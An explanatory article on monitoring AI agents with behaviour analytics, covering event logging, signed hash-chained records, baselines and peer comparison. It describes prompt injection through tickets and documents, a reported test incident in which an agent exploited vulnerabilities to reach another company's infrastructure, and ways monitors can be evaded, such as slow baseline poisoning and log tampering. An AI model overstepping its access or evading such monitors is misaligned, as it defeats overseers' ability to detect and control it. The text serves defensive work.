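# Runtime monitoring of AI agents with behaviour analytics and risk scoring

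## What behaviour analytics is and why it is applied to AI agents

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is a computer security method that learns the normal activity of people, machines and software in an organisation and flags departures from it. Security companies developed it to catch dishonest employees and intruders using stolen accounts. Since 2025, several have extended it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases, files, e-mail and command lines.

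A company might use an AI agent to answer support tickets. Any customer could write in, so the company lets the agent read every record in its customer database. On an ordinary day the agent handles about a hundred tickets and opens two or three records for each. One day it opens six thousand records, most for customers who have no ticket.

Access control does not detect when an agent reads far more customer records than its ticket requires. When a request reaches the database, the access-control software checks only whether the account has permission to read customer records. It checks each request separately, without considering the ticket or how many records the agent has already read, so it allows the last read for the same reason as the first. After six thousand such reads, the log shows no refusals. *AEBA*, Hunt's article for the security company Securonix, describes the same gap: if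 an agent suddenly retrieves far more data than usual, its permissions are of very little help in judging whether there is a problem.

Narrower permissions would help. The principle of least privilege gives each account only the access its role requires, and Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) extends it from employees to agents. Microsoft has since announced permissions that last only as long as one approved task, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions*. If permissions were limited to what each ticket needs, most of the six thousand reads would fail. But many tasks do not come with a list of the records they need ("find out why refunds are late this month"), and an agent can still misuse the access it does need. A fixed limit of, say, 500 records a day would also catch this case, but somebody would have to choose a sensible number for every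 agent and keep it up to date, whereas behaviour analytics derives the number from the agent's own history.

### Agents, tool calls and the security team

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a database by itself. In an agent, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a customer-lookup tool and a customer number. The surrounding software carries out the request under some account or key and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a final answer. Handling one support ticket may take a dozen such rounds, and each can leave a log entry.

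The same loop exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads redirect what it does. The company's instructions, the customer's ticket and the retrieved records all reach the model as text, so the model may follow a sentence in the ticket that asks for an export of the customer list as if the company had written it. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) recounts an example from Microsoft in which an agent that processes expense claims reads a hidden instruction in an outside document and attempts an operation unrelated to expenses.

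In larger organisations, alarms go to the security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks and investigates them. The team uses a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers events from the organisation's separate security tools into one log and analyses them (IBM, *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*). Many SIEM alarms go off when events match a rule written beforehand, such as ten failed log-ins within a minute. The support agent in the example doesn't trigger any rule of that kind.

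### Where UEBA came from and how it works

IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics* dates the field to the early 2010s, when organisations recognised that guarding the network's edge did little against threats that operated through legitimate accounts. Early products profiled only people. In 2015 the research firm Gartner added "entity" to the name to cover servers, routers and other devices. That October, Varonis (2015), a vendor listed in Gartner's new market guide, repeated the guide's argument that such products are worth buying because they detect malicious or abusive behaviour that SIEM and data loss prevention (software that stops sensitive files from leaving the organisation) often miss.

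UEBA did not last long as a separate market. Gartner's *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018) predicted that the stand-alone market would cease to exist by 2021 because other security products would absorb the technique. It named Exabeam and Securonix as UEBA vendors that had already built their own SIEM systems. Both companies now sell versions of UEBA for AI agents as additions to those systems.

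A UEBA system first collects data from firewalls, sign-in records, antivirus software and, for staff, personnel databases, since an employee who has just given notice may deserve a closer look. It then computes a baseline, a statistical description of normal behaviour over a stated period. Sadowski and colleagues describe comparing an account's behaviour with its own past behaviour and with that of its peers. The support agent would be compared with its usual two or three hundred records a day, nearly all with an open ticket, and with what the company's other support agents do.

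The system then compares new activity with the baseline and scores it, usually from 0 to 100. According to Sadowski and colleagues, the score reflects how likely an event is to be anomalous, how abnormal it is, and how likely such an anomaly is to indicate a threat. Analysts can then start with the highest-scoring accounts instead of working through alerts one by one. In IBM's examples, several failed log-ins in a short time get a low score, while a user who plugs in multiple USB drives and downloads in an abnormal pattern gets a higher one. A run of low scores over weeks can also reveal a slow theft.

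A person then investigates. This step is unavoidable when, as is common, the system was trained on activity that nobody has labelled good or bad. Such a system can show that six thousand reads are abnormal for this agent but not whether they are wrong, and Sadowski and colleagues leave that interpretation to the analyst.

The analysts were also cautious about how well behaviour analytics worked. Buyers found that deployment took more time and labour than vendors promised. The analysts judged profiling "still not sufficiently proven" for privileged users, software developers and knowledgeable insiders, whose work can be highly irregular, and they advised organisations to keep writing their own rules. Their warning was about people, but agents that write code or administer servers do much the same irregular work, so profiling will probably have trouble with them too.

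### How far an agent resembles an insider

In security, an insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems. Security teams usually sort insiders into malicious, such as a salesperson who copies the client list before joining a competitor; negligent, such as a salesperson who emails the list to the wrong address; and compromised, meaning that an attacker is using the insider's account. A compromised insider may have done nothing wrong beyond losing a password. Exabeam (2025) placed three risks from AI agents alongside these classes, namely that an agent may be "malfunctioning, misaligned, or outright subverted".

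AI agents resemble human insiders most closely in their position. They hold valid credentials, work inside the organisation's outer defences and have a history against which a security team can compare their latest actions. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025), a notice to customers, likens agents to human insiders who process data at machine speed. In a broader argument quoted by Help Net Security, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says that any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, an argument that does not depend on agents having motives of their own.

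The comparison does not extend to motive. Hunt holds that agents have neither wisdom nor intent, but a security team can ask whether a person meant harm without settling that question. An agent's activity is malicious when it serves such a person, who may be an attacker manipulating the agent, a thief with its credentials, or its own user. Exabeam's 2026 white paper, *Agent Behavior Analytics*, describes a scenario very close to the opening example, in which a malicious employee reconfigures an agent authorised to process support tickets so that it sends customer data to an outside destination. The insider in this case is the employee, who uses the agent as an instrument. Erroneous activity is harmful or unauthorised action that nobody intended to be harmful and that arises from a misunderstanding, a fault or a bad configuration.

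Exabeam's "misaligned" agent, one that pursues something other than what its owner wanted, has no exact human equivalent. Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, argues in Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'* that developers train models to achieve results without optimising them for an organisation's norms or judgement, so agents may behave in unintended ways even without an attacker. Hunt points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's technology, during a test, reportedly exploited a series of vulnerabilities and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing the objective it had been given. This is erroneous activity by the definition above. However, it illustrates Hunt's point about permissions imperfectly, because an agent that exploits vulnerabilities is breaking access rules, and conventional defences might catch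 it.

Compromise also covers two different events, key theft and prompt injection. When someone steals an agent's key, as with an employee's password, requests may start to arrive from an unfamiliar machine or country, which UEBA systems have long looked for. Prompt injection can leave these signals unchanged, because the agent still uses its own key and runs on its usual server, and only the content of its actions changes. The nearest human parallel is an employee whom a fraudster persuades to make a payment.

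Some of the evidence used to investigate employees is also unavailable for agents. Sadowski and colleagues reported in 2018 that the better products for catching malicious employees analysed e-mails, performance reviews and social media as well as log files, because intent is hard to assess from logs alone. An agent has no grievances or plans to resign for such sources to reveal. Investigators can instead examine its instructions, configuration and assigned task, if anyone has kept them, and these are in some respects better evidence than a performance review.

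### The extension to agents since 2025

Exabeam announced its first product of this kind on 9 September 2025. It fed records from Google Agentspace, a Google service for workplace agents, and Model Armor, Google's safety filter for AI systems, into Exabeam's existing analytics. On the same day, Wilson (2025), Exabeam's chief AI and product officer, called it the first stage of "Agent Behavior Analytics" in *Securing the Future of Work*. Wilson has since claimed that Exabeam was the first company to apply UEBA to AI agents. BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents* reports this claim without independent confirmation. To show the need, Exabeam cited its own study, in which 93% of organisations had "either experienced or anticipate" a rise in insider threats driven by AI. That figure mixes events with expectations and provides little evidence of how often agents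 misbehave. The announcement included no detection rate or false alarm count.

Microsoft followed within months. On 18 November 2025, *Announcing New Microsoft Purview Capabilities to Protect GenAI Agents* (Ranganathan, 2025) introduced agent-specific risk indicators and behavioural analytics as part of a product for managing insider risk among staff. A preview began in December, and Microsoft planned general release by late April 2026. The company automatically enabled a "Risky Agents" policy for every agent that customers hosted on its Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry platforms. Customers can adjust or delete the policy, which raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds configured thresholds. In October 2026 Microsoft added a continuously updated risk assessment for each agent and "Guardian Agents", AI agents that watch other agents.

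Exabeam widened its coverage to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini on 1 April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026) reports that the new profiles track request volumes, the amount of text processed, tool calls, web sessions and outbound activity. How much of this activity a customer can see depends on the platform. Exabeam acknowledges in a white paper that Copilot's built-in activity remains only partly observable because Microsoft does not provide a comprehensive feed of it.

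Securonix launched "Governed AI Agent Detection and Response" on 5 August 2026. According to Lagonsin's *Securonix expands SIEM with Sentinel & AI risk tools* (2026), the company designed it to detect abnormal agent activity, risky tool use, unusual prompts and signs of compromise in systems such as Claude and GitHub Copilot. Hunt calls the underlying practice "Agent and Entity Behavior Analytics", or AEBA. In October, the Swiss-based firm Exeon released AgentGuard, which Help Net Security's *Exeon expands threat detection to shadow AI and autonomous agents* (2026) describes as detecting deviations from expected agent behaviour. CrowdStrike (2026) then announced "Agent Insider Threat Detection", which emphasises the agent that drifts or falls under someone else's control and "never breaks a rule".

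The method goes by competing names, but it is recognisably user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which profiles normal activity and raises an alarm when behaviour departs from it. Demand seems to be growing faster than teams' ability to apply it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reported in November that AI agents are the top priority in organisations' plans to invest in behavioural security, but that many teams struggle to establish what normal agent activity looks like.

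### The monitoring system from log to response

A monitoring system for agents starts with the event record, which is the log entry for one action, such as a tool call, a file read or a permission change. The record is most useful if the agent has an agent identity, meaning its own account or key rather than one belonging to the person it works for. The system computes the agent's baseline from the accumulated records and may also compare the agent with a peer group of agents that have the same purpose.

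The monitoring system then gives each new action or sequence of actions a deviation score, which measures its distance from the baseline. It combines this score with the harm the action could do to produce a risk score, so six thousand reads of customers' bank details rank above six thousand reads of their newsletter preferences. Misuse of data often shows in how much data is moved or where it is sent. A configuration change, such as switching off a log, may take only one action, so the monitoring system has to look for it differently.

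When the risk score crosses a threshold, the system raises an alarm. The threshold determines how many harmless actions an analyst has to review. The analyst looks for the cause, such as a new assignment, a fault, an injected instruction or a stolen key. A run-time safeguard, a control that acts while the agent is working, may block an action, ask a person for approval or cut the agent's permissions. It often has to act before the analyst finds the cause, because an agent can read thousands of records in the time a person takes to open the alarm. For the support agent, the system might suspend bulk reading immediately but still let the agent open the record for its current ticket.

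## Recording what an agent does and for whom

A monitoring system can analyse only what the organisation has logged. Suppose the support agent's database logs only the account used, the time and the customer number for each read. The security team could still see that the agent had made six thousand reads instead of the usual two or three hundred. But it could not tell whether the agent was checking every customer's account for a billing error at a manager's request or following an instruction injected through a ticket, because the log would include neither the request nor the ticket.

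A useful event record identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the task, such as by ticket number. It also lists the tool, the arguments (the values the model passed to it), the data the call touched and the result. The arguments alone can be misleading, because a search for "refunds in March" may return three refunds or nine thousand. The event record therefore also needs a count of the results and, ideally, a label for how sensitive they were.

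The log should also include refused calls. If the support agent tried forty times to open payroll files and was refused each time, a log of completed actions would not show the attempts. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents that treats every tool call as a proposal from the model, which the host application may permit or refuse. The software records both the call and the decision.

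Monitoring also requires a record of changes to the agent itself, such as a new model version, an edited prompt or an extra tool. If the company moves the support agent to a new model on Tuesday and the agent's reads double on Wednesday, an analyst who knows about the change can check that innocent explanation first.

Six security agencies from five countries recommend a still longer list of things to record in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The list includes the agent's use of memory and the model's internal reasoning, which is the text that many models write before they act. This text may help explain an action, but it may not match what the agent does, and the agencies advise organisations to flag discrepancies between the two.

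### Where to record it

An organisation can record an agent's events at four main points: the identity provider, the tool gateway, the device the agent runs on, and the application that runs the agent. The identity provider checks an account's credentials and issues the tokens that give access to other systems. The tool gateway is a server that the organisation routes tool calls through. The application assembles the prompt and carries out the model's tool calls.

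| Recording point | What its log can contain | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Sign-ins, new tokens, changes of permission | What the agent does with a token |
| Tool gateway | Tool calls, arguments, results | Calls that take another route; the ticket and prompt, unless the application sends them |
| Device | Programs, files, network connections | The contents of encrypted traffic; agents that run elsewhere |
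| Application | Prompts, retrieved text, model version, tool calls, approvals | What an outside tool does after it receives a call; agents that staff run in other applications |

On the day of the six thousand reads, the identity provider's log would probably look normal, with one sign-in and one valid token. The gateway's log would contain every read, unless the agent could bypass the gateway, for example by contacting the database directly from a command line. The gateway also records only what a tool sends back. If a reporting tool returns "done" but also copies the report to an outside server, the log contains only the "done". The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an attacker could use tools this way to remove data unnoticed.

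An agent's activity on a device can look just like its user's. The *i³ Threat Advisory* from DTEX, which sells insider-risk monitoring, examines a desktop agent that simulates mouse clicks and typing. When the agent opened applications and entered text, the activity matched a person's, including the parent process (the program that starts another program). DTEX identified the agent by a process named "operate", which started a second, Python process. DTEX attributes whatever happened between the start and end of that process to the agent. For another agent, which ran inside a website, DTEX had to inspect the contents of web traffic to find out what the user had asked it to do.

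According to Netwrix's *System logs* (2026), security practitioners argue that behaviour alone can't reliably distinguish an agent from a script, and that the chain of parent processes is also needed. Speed is a poor substitute for this chain because ordinary attack scripts, as Netwrix points out, also correct a failed command and retry it almost instantly. If the agent's software runs on a remote machine, the local device has no record of the chain.

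The application usually has the most complete information because it handles the ticket, the prompt and the tool calls together. However, an agent that can edit files on the same machine may be able to edit the application's log. When a vendor hosts the application, as Microsoft does with Copilot, the customer receives only the events the vendor exports.

The four logs are much more useful if an analyst can join them. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records and attach a shared trace identifier. An analyst could then find the ticket, the tool call and the database read with one search, instead of matching them by time. The analyst could also check the separate records against each other. If the agent's record lists three reads and the database's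 lists six thousand, at least one is wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the scheme for auditors who reconstruct events afterwards, and leave its use in live monitoring out of scope.

### One event record in detail

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a record format specifically for behaviour analytics. Hunt uses the same abbreviation for the practice in general, but here it refers to a technical specification. The specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

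The draft is not a standard. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, posted it in April 2026, and the IETF lists it as an individual's document with no intended status in the series where the IETF publishes its standards. It was due to expire on 17 October 2026. Sharif has since posted a successor, dated 26 August 2026, which expires on 27 February 2027 and leaves the event format unchanged. Neither version reports an implementation or a test.

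The draft's example is an event in which an agent makes a payment. Its main fields are as follows.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| agentId | agent:acme-payments-01 | The agent |
| hostRuntimeId | host:prod-us-east-cluster-7 | The environment that runs the agent |
| ts | 1744746000 | Seconds since the start of 1970, which gives 19:40 UTC on 15 April 2025 |
| seq | 14823 | The event's place in this agent's numbered series |
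| prevHash | 3f4a8b2c… | The hash of event 14822 |
| category | tool | One of eight broad classes of event |
| payload | agentpass_pay, 2500, USD, allowed | The tool, part of its arguments and the outcome |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data changes the fingerprint completely. Sharif specifies the hash function SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different record with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Each event includes the hash of the previous one, so the events form a chain.

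The signature goes in an envelope around the event. The software that runs the agent first arranges the record's fields in a standard order, so that identical records always produce identical hashes. It then joins five values into one string:

`ts seq agentId hostRuntimeId SHA-256(record)`

The software signs this string with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make it.

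The payment event is marked "allowed", which means that the agent had permission to make the call. An analyst would need a separate tool-response event to learn whether the money moved. The event's category is "tool" because the agent paid by calling a tool, so a count of events in the format's "payment" category would miss it unless the software also wrote a payment event.

More importantly, the format has no standard field for the user or the task. Developers could add both to the payload, but they might do so in different ways. The omission is odd because Sharif's proposed baseline includes the cost of each task, which nobody can compute without knowing which events belong to which task.

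### How a deleted or forged entry comes to light

Suppose an intruder deletes event 14823 to hide the payment. The sequence numbers now jump from 14822 to 14824, and event 14824 contains a hash that does not match event 14822. The intruder could renumber event 14824 and replace the hash inside it, but the signature covers both, so the signature check would fail. If the intruder instead changed the amount from 2500 to 25, the altered record would have a new hash, which would match neither its own signature nor the hash stored in event 14824.

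An intruder might instead add false entries, perhaps to make unusual payments look routine. The intruder cannot sign them without a valid private key, and Sharif requires the program that collects events to reject unsigned or wrongly signed entries and log the attempt. The system also rejects duplicates and, in normal operation, events whose timestamps are off by more than about 300 seconds, which should stop an intruder from resending a genuine old event. Sharif also requires a nonce (a value used only once) for this purpose, but the list of mandatory fields does not include one, unless each event's random identifier serves as the nonce.

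Some tampering would escape these checks. An intruder who has the private key can alter event 14823 and then recompute and sign every later event. If someone deletes the newest events, the gap stays hidden until the agent acts again and a later event is recorded. Sending each event immediately to a separate system makes both attacks harder, because the intruder has to change the second copy too. But if the software never writes an event for an action, no number is missing and every signature is valid. Finding that omission requires an independent record, such as the bank's or the database's own log.

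Sharif allows either the agent or the software around it to sign events, but Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records of itself, though useful, cannot on their own settle a dispute with a third party. They suggest registering important records in an append-only log run by someone else. The log issues a receipt for each entry so that nobody can later deny the entry existed. AGTP-LOG, another Internet-Draft posted with the IETF (2026), gives the signing key to the log's operator so that an agent cannot forge its own history.

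The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete one. They describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. When a malicious employee asks it to patch every machine and "clean up the firewall logs", the agent does both.

### Whose action it was

The employee in that scenario is outside the privileged IT group. If the log identifies only the patching agent, the deletion looks authorised, because the agent has permission to make it. An investigator needs the requester's name to see that someone without that permission used the agent to get around the restriction.

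The opposite confusion arises when an agent works under a person's account. DTEX notes that agents run with their user's permissions unless someone restricts them. Suppose a contracts manager's agent downloads 400 contracts while she is in a meeting. The file server logs the downloads in her name, so the UEBA system raises her risk score. If the agent does this every week, its downloads become part of her baseline, and a thief using her account could download just as many without standing out. The manager could also blame the agent for downloads she made herself, and nobody could disprove this from the log.

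Giving each agent its own identity removes this confusion. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, keeping a registry of agents, and denying access to any agent or key not in the registry. Agents should not share a key, because the key would then not identify which agent made a call.

If the log identifies only the agent, though, an investigator can't tell whom it was acting for. Kühlewind and Birkholz include both the agent and the user in their sample record of an agent adding an event to a calendar. The actor is agent-42, an "on behalf of" field contains user-123, and a delegation chain lists the two in order. The record also gives the permission the agent used and when it expires. When agent-42 passes work to a sub-agent, a second record identifies both agents, the permission passed on and when it expires.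 No agent may remove or reorder the earlier names in the chain, and the access token the agent presents to the calendar service carries a cryptographic version of the chain.

These records would also let a monitoring system check whether an agent has passed on more permissions than it was entitled to. In the samples, agent-42 uses a permission to write to the calendar and a minute later gives its sub-agent permission to send e-mail. The samples are only illustrations, and agent-42 might hold a second permission, but an auditor would want to know where the right to send e-mail came from. Sharif requires that a child agent's permissions not exceed its parent's and that the analysis software raise an alert if they do.

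Delegation can also cross company boundaries. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent. Without linked records from all three, the user cannot tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

Even a complete chain does not prove that the user wanted the action. If a hidden instruction in a meeting invitation makes agent-42 delete a calendar, the chain will still consist of user-123 and agent-42. To find the instruction, an investigator needs the text the agent retrieved, so the log should include the agent's sources as well as its tool calls.

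### What official guidance requires

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six co-authors, announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies recommend logging tool use and its results in human-readable form, changes of identity and privilege, and all exchanges between agents. They also recommend that delegations have expiry times and a recorded chain of grants. They do not prescribe a log format or retention period, so two organisations could both follow the guidance and still produce logs that are hard to compare.

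The agencies also acknowledge that comprehensive logs of agents become very large and repetitive, which makes it harder to find meaningful information in them. Sharif says agents generate events at ten to a thousand times the rate of human users, but doesn't cite a measurement. Netwrix reports that after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used an AI model to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 logged actions. It had to use an open-weight model, which it could run itself, because a commercial model's safety filters kept blocking the attack data.

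In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a possible project. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on what guidance to give about identifying, authorising and auditing agents, and about non-repudiation, which means preventing someone from credibly denying an action. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST would look for ways to trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the person who delegated the permission. It would adapt existing sign-in and authorisation standards, such as OAuth, instead of inventing new ones.

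The EU's AI Act may add a firmer obligation, since it will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) offers a companion logging format with that law in mind. It also links records by their hashes but makes signatures optional, and it too is only a draft.

### The user's privacy

An agent's log can reveal a great deal about the agent's user. A log of full prompts would include requests to draft a sick note, rewrite a complaint about a manager or explain a medical bill. Tool call results can add customers' details and passwords, so someone who steals the log may not need to break into the systems it covers.

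Prompts are also valuable evidence. In one advisory, DTEX describes an investigation in which no technical indicator linked an insider to activity on a server. The insider's conversations with an AI tool provided the missing context and led investigators to focus on the organisation's most sensitive data. DTEX does not name the organisation or give much detail. It also recommends distinguishing agent activity from human activity, partly to uncover "time theft", in which employees let an agent do their work unnoticed. An organisation that collects prompts to catch data thieves could easily use them to monitor its staff's work, unless it limits who may search the log and for what purpose.

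Sharif requires organisations to minimise the personal information in events, encrypt stored events, control and audit access to them, and follow the retention rules in laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. When an analyst only needs to connect events, Sharif prefers a hash or a substitute token to a real name. The payment example already does this for the merchant. A monitoring system could still count the different customers the support agent looked up without knowing who they were. But plain hashes protect short identifiers poorly, because anyone can hash every possible six-digit customer number in moments and compare the results. The organisation should instead use a hash that depends on a secret key, or random tokens.

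Deletion is harder to reconcile with a tamper-evident log. If a former customer has a legal right to erasure and the company removes their details from event 14823, the hash in event 14824 no longer matches. Sharif accepts that erasure may partly break the chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz would keep the conversation elsewhere and register only its hash. The company could then delete the conversation without breaking the chain, but an investigator could no longer read what the user had asked for.

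The trace identifier also creates a risk, because every service that receives it can link the user's activity to records that other services hold. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to join the records. With separate identifiers, the security team would again have to match events by time.

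## Learning what is normal for an agent

Once the log is in place, the monitoring system can work out what the agent usually does. It reduces the agent's past events to a few measurements, called features, and stores the normal range of each. These ranges form the baseline. Six features would cover most of the support agent's work.

| Feature | Ordinary day | Day of the six thousand reads |
|---|---|---|
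| Event rate | About 1,200 tool calls, if each ticket takes a dozen | About 7,000 |
| Mix of tools | About a fifth of calls are customer look-ups | More than four-fifths are look-ups |
| Resources touched | Records of customers with an open ticket | Mostly records without a ticket |
| Volume read | 200 to 300 records | 6,000 records |
| Destinations | Replies to the customers who wrote in | The same, unless the agent sends the records elsewhere |
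| Order of actions | Open the ticket, look up the customer, reply | One look-up after another, with no reply between them |

A different misuse would change fewer of these measures. If the agent fetched all six thousand records with one broad search, its event rate and mix of tools would look ordinary, and only the volume and the resources would be unusual. If it read its usual 250 records but sent them to an outside address, the volume would be normal but the destination would be new.

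The minimum baseline that Sharif proposes covers only some of this list. It includes the event rate, the mix of event categories, the number of distinct tools used per unit of time, the cost of each task and, where relevant, the agent's working hours. It has no field for the resources an agent touches, the volume it reads or the order of its actions, although developers may add their own. The broad search would probably show up only as a higher cost per task, because the model has to process a long result. The mix of categories would not help much either, since nearly everything a support agent does falls into one category, "tool".

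For agents that make payments, Sharif adds a measure of how concentrated the payments are, such as the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the recipients' squared shares. If four suppliers each receive a quarter of the money, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one supplier's share then rises to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, the index rises to 0.52, even if the total paid stays the same.

### Novelty, amount and sequence

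The simplest test is whether an action is new for the agent. The system keeps a list of pairs, such as an agent and a database table or an agent and an e-mail domain, and raises an alarm when a new pair appears. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector that keeps such baselines in 16 areas and raises an alert when, for example, a dataset has a new reader or a program sends data to a new destination.

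The result of the novelty test depends on how finely the system defines a pair. The support agent reads the customer table every day, so six thousand more reads of that table would not count as new. If the system paired the agent with each individual customer, almost every ticket would produce an alarm. The test works best for things that rarely change, such as tools, tables and outside addresses.

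For amounts, the system needs an average that keeps up with the agent's work. A common choice is the exponentially weighted moving average, in which recent days count for more than old ones:

`m_t = a·x_(t-1) + (1−a)·m_(t-1)`

Here x_(t-1) is the number of records the agent read yesterday, m_(t-1) is the average the system used yesterday, and m_t is the average it will use today. The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the average adapts. Today's count is left out so that an unusual day cannot raise the standard against which the system judges it. Replacing m_(t-1) with its own formula, and repeating the step, gives:

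`m_t = a·x_(t-1) + a(1−a)·x_(t-2) + a(1−a)²·x_(t-3) + …`

Each day therefore has (1−a) times the weight of the day after it, or 0.92 times when a = 0.08. An observation loses half its weight after k updates, where 0.92^k = 0.5, so k = ln 0.5 / ln 0.92, or about 8.3. That takes about eight days if the system updates the average once a day, but only about eight minutes if it updates every minute.

The system then measures how far today's count x lies from the average, in units of the usual spread s (the standard deviation):

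`z = |x − m| / s`

Suppose the support agent reads an average of 250 records a day, with a standard deviation of 25. A busy day with 320 reads has a z-score of 2.8, while a day with 6,000 reads has a z-score of 230. Many systems treat a score above 3 as unusual, but that convention suits counts that cluster evenly around their average. Agents often sit idle and then work in bursts, so Sharif also stores percentiles. The agent exceeded its 99th percentile rate in only 1% of past minutes. That still amounts to about 14 minutes a day, so exceeding this rate cannot justify an alarm by itself.

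What happens after an alarm matters too. Suppose the system adds the six thousand reads to the history and updates the spread in the same weighted way:

`s_t² = (1−a)·(s_(t-1)² + a·(x_(t-1) − m_(t-1))²)`

The next morning the average is 710 and the standard deviation is about 1,560. A second theft of 6,000 records now scores only 3.4, and a theft of 3,000 scores 1.5. The system should therefore keep flagged values out of the baseline until an analyst has cleared them. But after a legitimate change, such as a new assignment, the baseline stays out of date until an analyst clears the new values.

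The order of actions can reveal unusual behaviour even when each action and amount is normal. The support agent looks up customers and sends e-mails all day, but it normally e-mails the customer it has just looked up. A basic sequence test counts how often each action has followed each other action. If the agent has exported a file straight after only 10 of its last 10,000 look-ups, that step is rare, even if exports are common in other tasks.

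*Trajectory Guard* (2026) shows how ignoring the order of an agent's steps can weaken a detector. The first version of its detector turned each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the steps of a task and looked for unusual averages. It scored below 0.70 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only when a detector catches every anomaly and raises no false alarms. According to the paper, averaging dilutes the abnormal step, so one odd step among twenty contributes only a twentieth of the result. A second version, which compared the steps with the assigned task, reached about 0.82 but still ignored their order.

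### Slow change and two windows

A moving average adapts to legitimate changes in an agent's work, but an attacker can exploit this by changing the agent's behaviour gradually. Suppose an attacker who controls the support agent makes it read 2% more records each day. It reads 250 on the first day and 255 on the next, a difference nobody would notice. After 90 days of this growth, the daily count has risen by a factor of 5.94, to almost 1,500 records. The moving average lags by about 20%, and the spread widens as the gap grows. If the increase is smooth, the z-score stays below 2 and settles at about 1.3, however long the growth continues.

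Security researchers call this baseline poisoning. To detect it, Sharif requires the system to compare each event with two baselines, a short-term one over a recommended 24 hours and a long-term one over 90 days. A large difference between the baselines is itself a reason for an alert. The short baseline catches a sudden burst quickly, while the long one changes too slowly for a few days of unusual activity to redefine what is normal.

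How well the long baseline resists poisoning depends on when the system renews it, which Sharif does not specify. If the 90-day window moves forward every day, it gradually fills with the attacker's reads. After 90 days of 2% daily growth, the latest day's count is six times the original level but only a little over twice the window's average of about 690 records. At 0.5% a day, the attacker needs about a year to reach the same increase, and each day's count is then only about 24% above the moving average. A fixed reference from a period the security team has reviewed would show the full increase in both cases.

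A growing business could produce the same curve. If the company gains customers at 2% a day, the agent will handle more tickets and read more records. Reads per ticket can distinguish the two explanations. If the business is growing, the agent still opens two or three records for each ticket. If an attacker is driving the increase and tickets hold steady at a hundred a day, reads per ticket rise from 2.5 to almost 15. This is another reason to record the ticket number with every read.

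*Recursive Governance* (2026) tested a drift monitor on 17 simulated agents, with 100 runs of each. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose behaviour the experimenters had shifted, and none of the other ten. But the shift was large, putting the seven agents at 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold, so the result gives little evidence of whether the monitor would catch a change of 2% a day. The result also depended on how the experimenters set the threshold, and under another calibration method, three of the ten unshifted agents received a mild warning.

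### Comparison with similar agents

Comparing an agent with its peers gives the system a standard that does not depend on the agent's own past. Suppose the company runs eight support agents. If all eight double their reads on the morning after a service failure, each looks unusual against its own history but normal beside the others, so they probably share a cause. If one agent's reads have crept up to 1,500 a day while the other seven still read about 250, the comparison reveals slow poisoning that the agent's own moving average missed because it rose with the reads.

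The quality of the comparison depends on the choice of peers. A support agent that handles billing disputes will read more records than one that resets passwords, so a group called "support" may be too broad. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating attacks on computers, compares a suspicious item with the most similar item it knows and with harmless items of the same type. Under its instructions, a difference makes the item an anomaly only if the differing behaviour itself looks suspicious.

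An attacker may also try to choose which peers an agent is compared with. A compromised agent could claim to belong to a group that routinely moves large amounts of data, or the attacker could create a dozen agents that all misbehave in the same way and so look normal when compared with one another. Sharif therefore requires a recognised authority to sign each group's membership list, which states the group's purpose and the dates for which it is valid.

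Signed lists do not help when the same attack reaches the whole group. Eight support agents may share a model, a prompt and a help document, and an instruction hidden in that document could redirect all of them at once, whereas eight human employees are unlikely to fall for one fraudulent e-mail in the same way on the same morning. Each agent would then still match its peers. The company can reduce the risk of missing such an attack by also comparing each agent with its own long-term baseline.

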